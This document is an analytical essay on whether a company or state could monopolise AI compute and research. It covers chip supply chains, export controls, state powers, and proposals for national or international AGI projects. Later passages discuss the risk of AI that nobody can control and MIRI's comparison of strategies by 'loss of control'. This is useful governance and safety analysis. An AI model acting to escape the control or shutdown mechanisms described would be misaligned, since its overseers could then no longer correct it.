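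The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives TSMC the vast majority of world capacity in two recent generations of manufacturing, called 3 and 5 nanometres. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an AI company could get more by outbidding phone makers. Outbidding them will get harder as AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process, where TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) already reported a squeeze in April.

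High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that supply the logic dies with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and all three have effectively sold out. The four designers took nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the older H200. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

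TSMC then packages the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. Packaging delayed production in late 2024 and early 2025, but it has proved easier to expand than memory. TrendForce reports that TSMC has nearly doubled its packaging capacity in each of the past three years and now runs ten advanced packaging plants. Some orders have gone to SPIL, Amkor and Intel.

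The designers don't own the factories that make their chips, but a better design gets more computing power out of the same factories. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 23 million H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* notes that the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

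Finally, the chips need a building and electricity. A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build. xAI finished its Colossus site, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW), will take four to five years. A site that needs its own large power plant may wait two to three years for it, and American plants of 0.1 to 1 GW have historically taken two to six years. A site that draws on the public grid has to wait for a connection, and the length of the wait depends on whether the local network has spare lines and generating capacity.

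| Stage | Main suppliers | Capacity and use | Time to add more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV lithography | ASML | No other source | 12–18 months for delivery |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, for the vast majority | AI used about 11% in 2024 and 2025 | 2 years to upgrade a fab, 4–5 to build one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | AI used nearly all of it in late 2025 | Shortage expected through 2027 |
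| Packaging | TSMC, with some orders going elsewhere | AI used 80–85% of TSMC's capacity in late 2025 | Capacity has nearly doubled each year |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia: 23 million H100e in 2026 | Limited by the stages above |
| Data centre | Many | Patel's forecast: 30 GW added in 2026 | 1–2 years, often longer above 1 GW |
| Large power plant | Many | Depends on the local grid | 2–3 years |

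### Why a bigger order takes longer

A developer that wants more compute depends on slower stages of this chain. It can rent up to about $30 million of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion of them in about half a year. At around $3 billion it has to build a data centre. At $300 billion it probably needs new fabs, and so has to wait four to five years. Epoch AI calculated that, across this range, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds roughly a year to the lead time, the delay between planning a project and using the result.

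Uncertainty about profit lengthens the delay. If investors knew that a thousandfold expansion would pay off, they could order everything at once and wait for the slowest part. In practice they prefer to expand about tenfold, see whether customers pay for the better models, and then decide on the next step. Longer lead times postpone each decision.

Epoch AI applied this argument to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times moved the date to about 2035. Epoch AI assumed that lead times grow by a year per tenfold increase, so they grow by less than two years over the 67-fold increase from $15 billion to a trillion dollars. The rest of the delay comes from waiting again at each step. The size of the effect is quite uncertain. In its caveats, Epoch AI used eight months per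 tenfold increase instead of a year, and thought four months was plausible.

The predicted slowdown hasn't arrived. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about three times its 2025 budget, well above the 2.2-fold trend. According to Epoch AI, the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The argument may still hold, because the longest waits begin only when AI needs more advanced logic than existing fabs can supply, and in 2025 most advanced logic wafers still went to other products. Developers can avoid some waiting by applying for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated the project like a wartime programme could speed it up further.

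The delay matters because everyone else keeps adding compute. Suppose a company decides in January 2027 that it wants half the world's compute. Any data centre it orders then will open in 2028 or 2029, and any fab in 2031 or 2032. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, an order equal to half of what exists in January 2027 will be about 7% of the total two years later, and less than 1% by the time the fab opens. The company therefore has to order half of a future total that nobody knows, and pay for much of it before it can tell whether the plan is working.

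A would-be monopolist would also have to wait for supplies. Memory makers have already promised nearly all their output, and Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* describes a report that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity going into 2026. A latecomer with unlimited money can buy other customers' reserved supply if they will sell, so in the first year or two a bid for dominance depends mostly on getting others to give up what they have.

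### A share in gigawatts

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.9 GW powered about 1.74 million H100e, or 1.09 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, half of the world's working compute, 8 million H100e, needed about 8.7 GW. Running it at full power all year would use about 76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, so this would be at most 16% of the total.

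OpenAI's chips are newer than average, so this may be a little low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 GW for 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's power totals include only the chips' rated power, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much. On that basis, half of the 16 million H100e would need nearly 11 GW, or 93 TWh a year.

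Eight million H100e would take about 11 or 12 sites the size of Anthropic and Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI puts that site at 700,000 H100e, 1.1 GW and $35 billion, so 8 million H100e would cost about $400 billion. No single site had 8 million H100e in 2025, but a dominant developer wouldn't need one, since it could run its experiments in several places.

By July 2026, AI compute drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. If compute grows 2.6-fold over the year, half the world's total at the end of 2026 would be about 21 million H100 equivalents. These would draw 23 GW at OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, and less with newer chips. Patel forecasts around 200 GW for 2028. Half of that would be 100 GW, which would use 876 TWh a year if it ran constantly, 80% more than all the world's data centres combined used in 2025.

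A company that could find a dozen very large sites could therefore have housed half the world's compute in 2025. Half of Patel's total for 2028 would take about 90 sites the size of New Carlisle, with enough power plants or grid connections to run them. If he is right about growth, the physical size of half the world's compute will rise more than tenfold in three years.

### Controlling one stage

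A company might get a dominant share much more cheaply by controlling something that every chip needs. If each chip takes *l* units of logic, *m* of memory and *p* of packaging, and the world has *L*, *M* and *P* units available, then the number of finished chips is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{L}{l}, \frac{M}{m}, \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

Only the scarcest input limits chip production, so a buyer that takes 80% of that input leaves everyone else with 20% of the chips, however much they have of the other inputs.

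The scarce inputs are cheap compared with finished data centres. The four big designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. Packaging was 15% to 19% of such spending, so they paid TSMC perhaps $8 billion to $10 billion for it. Half of AI capital expenditure in 2026 is about $500 billion. A developer that could have bought all of TSMC's packaging at 2025 prices, when packaging was the bottleneck, would have spent about 2% of that sum and stopped most of its rivals from getting new chips.

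A developer could try this by reserving capacity years ahead, signing an exclusive contract, or buying the supplier. In a mild version of this, large customers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's new lines, presumably in return for some of the output. AI companies are also expanding into more of the supply chain. A study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, summarised in Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), found that the American giants now operate in three or more of AI's five layers on average, from chips to consumer products. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains frontier models, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on contracts.

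The bottleneck moves, however. A developer that had cornered packaging in late 2024 would have found it much less useful a year later, when TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity and memory was the scarce part. Cornering advanced logic would be far more expensive, because the buyer would also have to outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Rivals would still have their existing chips even if a developer cornered the supply of new ones, although these older chips would become a small part of the growing total within a few years.

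Suppliers also have strong reasons to refuse exclusive contracts. A memory maker that sold everything to one developer would depend on that developer the next year, when its other customers had gone elsewhere or out of business. With several buyers, it can raise prices whenever demand exceeds supply. A developer seeking exclusivity would therefore have to compensate the memory maker for lost sales and a weaker position later, and outbid the excluded developers, who would offer up to whatever staying in business was worth to them. Shutting them out would cost far more than the $8 billion to $10 billion that packaging cost in a market with several buyers.

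Buying a supplier would be hard too. Apart from state-owned firms, no other company in Asia is worth as much as TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix, and their governments would have a say in any sale.

Much more capable AI might change this balance, but a lead of a few months may be too short. Suppose a developer has AI that can greatly improve ASML's machines, and its nearest competitor will have similar AI six months later. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could otherwise wait six months and work with the competitor. The developer could try to avoid this by hiring ASML's engineers, paying its suppliers to switch sides, or buying the company. But much of what ASML knows is in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection, and its factories contain years of its suppliers' output. Even a very capable AI would probably need months to replace all this, and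 the developer has only a six-month lead.

ASML's bargaining position depends on having a second buyer. If the leader could stop everyone else from developing such AI for years, ASML would gain nothing by waiting. A research monopoly might therefore give the leader control of the supply chain, which is hard to buy without such a monopoly.

### Export controls

The United States has tried to exclude China from this supply chain without buying any of it. In October 2022, it restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and the technology to make them, to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The policy relies on allied countries because some of the equipment China needs most comes from ASML, a Dutch company.

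Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has suffered most visibly. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the end of the estimate most favorable to Huawei. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't get EUV machines, and its best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips use. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will have Chinese-made HBM. Most of the others will use slower memory, or foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

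With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Adding ten times as much smuggled HBM would raise that to about 11% in 2028. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculated that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, roughly an eighth to a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

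Huawei does better on other measures. Its best chip of 2026 may match Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for serving users, and Huawei can connect thousands of chips into one system. But its weaker chips need more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia runs 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts each before cooling, nearly twice OpenAI's figure with cooling included.

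Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in Chinese state media, reported in September that Huawei had moved its next chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) found in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce high-bandwidth memory in volume, so an earlier release may not lead to many more chips.

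### The leaks

China has much more compute than Huawei's production suggests. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, counting Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

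Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which the rules allowed until recently. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites IFP's estimates that this remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling about 22%. If so, nearly half of China's AI compute comes through gaps in the controls.

The American government has opened and closed other routes itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule, which its successor never enforced. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that China would not get certain chips with a case-by-case review. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register, sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American users, and making chips for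 China may not take foundry capacity away from those users. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of these were H200s and all arrived, they would provide about as much compute as Huawei's whole production in 2026.

In November 2026, the US government moved to close the remote-access route. Data centres abroad now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than a small amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence or stop supplying these customers. Five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need licences to import advanced chips. The rule exempts recommendation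 systems for shops and social media. This exemption may be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also train advanced models.

If Chinese tenants leave, American companies may rent the same machines. Mint reports that investors have put more than $30 billion into data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, largely to serve Chinese firms, and that operators may cut prices to attract new tenants. Each chip re-rented this way would shift compute from Chinese companies to American ones. Some smaller operators might smuggle their chips into China instead.

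### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens the controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, and by 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thought that prompt action might "lock in" the longer lead. That lead is a prediction about the effect of policy. Anthropic estimated the lead at the time as at least several months.

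Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because the measures it recommends would weaken its Chinese competitors, but its main figure for chips comes from an outside analysis. In that analysis, Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same numbers as a generous case for Huawei, assuming two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. With half as many chips, Huawei would make only 1% as much computing power as Nvidia by 2027. David Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of just under 4% comes from a separate model based on memory supply, so the claim about Huawei looks sound.

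The claim about the lead is harder to support, because after four years of controls the best American models are still only six or seven months ahead of China's. If stricter enforcement cut off all of China's smuggled and remotely accessed compute, 46% of its total, the American advantage in compute would grow 1.85-fold. By the lead-time formula, this would add 2.3 months to the lead if effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and 4.1 months if it grows sixfold. IFP estimates that ending distillation would add about 6.5 months.

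| Enforcement | Present lead | From compute | From ending distillation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully effective | 7 months | 2–4 months | 6.5 months | 16–18 months |
| Half effective | 7 months | 1–2 months | 3 months | 11–12 months |

So a 12-month lead is plausible if enforcement is reasonably good, but even perfect enforcement would produce a lead well short of 24 months. The estimate could be too low. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia, so Chinese frontier research might lose more compute than the average Chinese user would. Anthropic also argued that a compute advantage turns into an algorithmic one. The formula leaves out this effect, which would lengthen the lead if American developers kept what they learned secret.

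There are also reasons to expect less from export controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites the Cold War, when the United States and its allies coordinated export controls that delayed their adversaries from getting technology but didn't stop them. Today's chip controls also give Chinese developers a reason to make Huawei's chips work well. DeepSeek failed to train one of its models on them even with Huawei's engineers on site, but Huawei learns from each attempt what to fix. A delay might still decide the outcome if AI research speeds up sharply during it.

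A research lead also may not carry over to the rest of the economy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China can use open models, which need less compute to run, throughout its factories and collect industrial data that nobody else has. Controls on training compute might do little to stop this.

Export controls limit the chips available to companies in China, but they have not brought any one developer close to a research monopoly. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI can all still buy from the same suppliers.

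## What a state could do that a company could not

A government can change how many developers there are, as well as who can buy chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 28% of the compute that the five largest frontier developers were using. To reach 90% by buying chips while the other four kept theirs, OpenAI would have needed about 23 times as many as it had. The American government could reach 100% without buying any, by merging the five companies or by closing four and giving their chips to the fifth.

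### Taxes, orders, licences and secrecy

A company that moved all its chips to research would lose the sales that pay for them. A state could pay for the chips with taxes, though businesses that relied on the models would object to losing access.

A state can also force owners to sell. Buying whole companies this way would be very expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Reports before Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. That is six to eight years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak rate, scaled to today's economy.

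The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president order companies to serve the government first. According to Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), administrations of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. A government that wanted more chips could put itself at the front of the queue, which would cost much less than persuading other buyers to give up their places, as a rich company would have to do.

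Officials have reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act against AI companies. It came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Washington Post report from November that defence officials had discussed using the act to make Nvidia's board reinstate its chief executive. One official reasoned that the government could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* (Attack of the Fanboy).

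The act could also help competing developers pool their research, which might break antitrust law if they did it on their own. Under section 708, the president can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement with much less legal risk. The attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that nothing less restrictive would do. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that the second Trump administration has authorised this twice, for munitions and for nuclear energy.

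A government that licenses frontier research could issue only one licence. The United States isn't close to that, but it has gained some influence over which models companies release. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order explicitly did not create mandatory licensing. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted in October that the administration had not published the framework behind it.

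The government has also pressured a single developer. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) describes how President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company sought to limit its use in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The defence secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them after 18 days. A court permanently blocked one of the supply-chain designations, but an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

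These measures restricted Anthropic's best models in a way no competitor could have, though they stopped short of taking over a laboratory. The legal limits are unclear. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes the executive's ability to impose large penalties on an AI company without a specific statute to constrain it. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, also warned against giving one president sole control of the industry.

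The same powers could make research less concentrated. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that each frontier developer promise to use at least 75% of its compute to serve users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute budget on training, research and internal work, so it would have to cut that share by about 60%, to 25%. If only American companies had to comply, every foreign developer's share of the world's research would rise.

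Secrecy law makes it easier for a state to hoard ideas. A company can sue a former employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but a state can make disclosure a crime, screen staff and forbid outsiders to publish. The United States has restricted information about nuclear weapon design since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Suppose a project finds half of all new ideas, and the world's stock of ideas doubles every year. By the earlier formula for hoarded ideas, the project leads by 12 months if it keeps all its ideas secret, but by only 5 months if half of them leak immediately.

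Finally, a state can use force to close a laboratory that ignores an order, or to defend data centres against attack. Force matters most against foreign rivals, who don't have to obey the state's laws.

### The size of an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a project like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people can. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the US energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what such a project could achieve by the end of 2027, assuming that the US government starts it, consolidates private compute, and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or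 Apollo did at its peak.

The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho supposed that the project would spend the Apollo amount for three years, with 80% going on hardware. An H100 gives 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. They also assumed that lower-precision arithmetic would double the speed, and that the chips would run at 40% of their peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The resulting number of operations is

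$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 2 \times 0.4 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

They also projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave 27 million H100e and about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure was 2 × 10^29 operations, about 500 times the largest training run at the time and 10,000 times GPT-4's. A run of that size would arrive about two years ahead of the existing trend.

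Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average use. They thought the government could supply this for about $8 billion from the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027, by using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. It could also requisition power from plants near large data centres already under construction.

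Berg and Ho's power estimate is probably too low. At the 1.09 kilowatts per H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, 27 million H100e would need 29 GW. Berg and Ho reasonably assumed that chips would become more efficient, but they also appear to have cut the power by 60% because the chips would do calculations at only 40% of their peak rate. Chips waiting for data still use a lot of power. Without that cut, their figures give about 18 GW, which would be very hard to supply at one site but much easier across many, since Patel expected the world to add 30 GW of AI compute in 2026 alone.

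Private spending has grown so much that the money no longer looks exceptional.

| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's compute budget, 2026 | $50 billion |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP | $122 billion |
| Apollo's peak share of US GDP | $244 billion |
| Hyperscalers' AI spending, 2026 | nearly $700 billion |
| World AI capital expenditure, 2026 | nearly $1 trillion |

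An Apollo-sized budget would be about a third of what the hyperscalers are already spending. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute, it would have about 28 million H100e at the end of 2027, slightly more than Berg and Ho's national project. The project would have a quarter of the world's compute by then if the total grows 2.6-fold a year, to about 108 million H100e. To get a dominant share, a state would therefore have to take over private chips or spend far more than an Apollo-sized budget.

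A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations may also be the wrong goal. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a two-thousandth of that, and much of the compute in a national project would probably be more useful for experiments. Berg and Ho pointed out that even a large run needs smaller test runs first, which take time however many chips the project has. They also warned that a war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for starting such a project, could cut off its supply of chips.

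The American government has not started anything on this scale. Leading developers have pledged $2.4 billion in compute to its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI for science, according to Townhall. That is 1% of one year's spending at Apollo's peak.

### What pooling would gain and lose

The five largest frontier developers used 6.13 million H100e at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 1.74 million. A project with all of it would have had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year, so it would have taken

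$$\frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 4} \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

or about 11 months to reach the same size on its own. Berg and Ho got a similar answer. They estimated that consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, and bring forward its growth by about a year.

The 11-month figure is based only on growth in chips. With software progress included, the field would make up a 3.5-fold difference in under five months. The gain also comes only once, so the project would have to keep adding chips to maintain it.

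The gain would be larger if the government stopped serving customers. All 6.13 million H100e would be available for research, about seven times OpenAI's research compute. That equals 17 months of growth in chips, or a little over seven months of growth in effective compute. Renting the five fleets would have cost about $67 billion to $100 billion a year at the usual price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, so a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's could have covered it. But the government would also have to make up for the companies' lost sales or persuade their shareholders to accept the loss.

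Pooling would let researchers use one another's secrets as well as one another's chips. If five equal laboratories have all been making the same discoveries, merging them adds no new ideas at first, but it frees four fifths of the staff to work on something else. The leading models were very close in ability in July 2026, so none of the laboratories can have been far ahead overall. But they may have had different secrets, and combining those could help a lot.

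Merging the companies would slow research for a while, because they use different chips and software and some of their best researchers might not want to work for the government. Anyone who left could use the companies' ideas elsewhere, unless secrecy law prevented it.

A single project might also back fewer approaches. If five laboratories each try a different idea with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, compared with 20% for a single project that puts everything into one idea. The single project could fund all five, but the people in charge would have to keep paying for ideas they didn't believe in. Today, an unpopular idea needs only one company or investor to support it. A project without competitors would also find it harder to tell whether it was falling short of what was possible.

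### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and her colleagues at the research organisation Forethought weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good, though they were very unsure.

The case for a single project is mainly about safety. Companies racing one another have less time to test their models or to stop when something looks dangerous. A single project would have no Western competitor, and if pooling resources gave it a bigger lead over China, it could slow down at the most dangerous point. It would also have fewer systems to protect from thieves, and probably more help from the government in protecting them.

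Having fewer projects might also mean fewer chances of a disaster. If each of five independent projects has a 5% chance of building an AI that nobody can control, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them does. A single project would be safer only if its own risk stayed below 23%, and centralising might push it above that by making the race with China worse.

Forethought thought it probably would. China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the project's models, or blockading Taiwan. American politicians might also find it hard to pause the project after justifying it as a way to beat China. Competition between Western companies has some safety benefits, because they examine one another's models and want to look more responsible than their competitors.

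Forethought reached its conclusion mainly because of the power a single project would have. The project would control the most capable AI in the West and work closely with the government, and nobody outside it would have the expertise or incentive to expose abuses. It also wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A government could require the project to sell access or accept outside oversight, but it could abandon those rules more easily than a company could ignore its competitors.

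Much of the disagreement depends on which danger seems greater. Hadshar and her colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept much more concentration of power in return for a slower race. The disagreement also depends on whether a government can protect several laboratories from foreign spies, because if it can, a single project loses one of its main advantages.

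Forethought disagreed with people who think the question is moot because AI development will centralise anyway. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but the market could still support more than one. Governments can get what they need through contracts, as they do with defence companies. They could also limit the leading developer's advantage by making that developer sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. By the lead-time formula, this would cap the lead from effective compute at about nine months if effective compute grew 24-fold a year.

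### Allied and international projects

A group of countries could give a single project more chips and make the project harder for one government to misuse. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot, grow gradually, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. He thought it would be more legitimate and secure than a project run by a large technology company or a single state.

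Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which host essential parts of the chip supply chain. They would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen.

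The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The founders would also split the encrypted weights among themselves, so that no government could run the model alone.

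Other countries could buy shares. Those that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would still get a share of the profits and cheap, limited access to the models. Those that kept training them would lose all trade in AI-related products. The plan therefore relies on excluding rivals as well as outspending them, and its main source of leverage is the chip supply chain. One weakness is that Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced logic chips, would not be a founder. Forethought left it out to make it easier for China to join.

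The United States might not agree to share control. Forethought suggested that, to persuade it, US allies could offer money, researchers and secure supplies of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Such threats are more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else. They are also much more dangerous then, because some countries might threaten military attacks.

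Countries outside the United States and China could also build their own project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggested that middle-sized economies pool their chips, data and researchers. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, so such a project could at best join the frontier. The EU plans five large computing centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, that minimum equals 1.25 million H100e, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The partnership would add another competitor and so make a research monopoly harder to get.

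### Stopping foreign rivals

Even if the United States merged all its developers, a Chinese laboratory could continue its work. By IFP's estimate, the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones and lead by about seven months. A merged American project with 3.5 times OpenAI's compute might have about 56 times as much as a leading Chinese laboratory. By the lead-time formula, that would add nearly five months to the lead.

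China could do the same, and might gain more from it. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 7 times as much AI compute as China. If each country put all its compute into one project, the American advantage would fall from 16 times today to about 7 times, because China's leading laboratories now hold a smaller share of their country's compute than American ones do. To turn a national monopoly into a world monopoly, the United States would have to stop Chinese frontier research, whether by agreement, by denying China chips, or by sabotage.

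An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Belfield proposed an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to monitor how countries regulate their developers. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a register, and inspectors would trace its owners and make random visits. Auditors could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be in use for an undeclared training run. Only countries that followed the rules could import advanced chips. Belfield thought this could work because the AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods, where each export-controlled item has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

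Checking compliance would become harder as algorithms improved. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions about chip use, a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 14,500 H100s. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, two years later about 400 would be enough to train an equally capable model. A cheat could hide 400 chips much more easily than 14,500. A ban on frontier research would slow this improvement, but inspectors would probably still have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

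Existing agreements between the United States and China don't go nearly this far. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary said their presidents agreed at a meeting in November that people should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. He added that this wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

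Denying China chips requires less trust but more help from allies. Export controls have slowed China without stopping it, and by the earlier estimate even perfect enforcement would give the United States a lead of only 16 to 18 months. Sabotage requires neither China's consent nor help from allied suppliers, but it could start a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several of these strategies. It was written by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The paper defines a "halt" as an enforced worldwide ban on dangerous AI development, and a "US National Project" as a US government attempt to build superintelligence first and use it to stop everyone else.

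| Strategy | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
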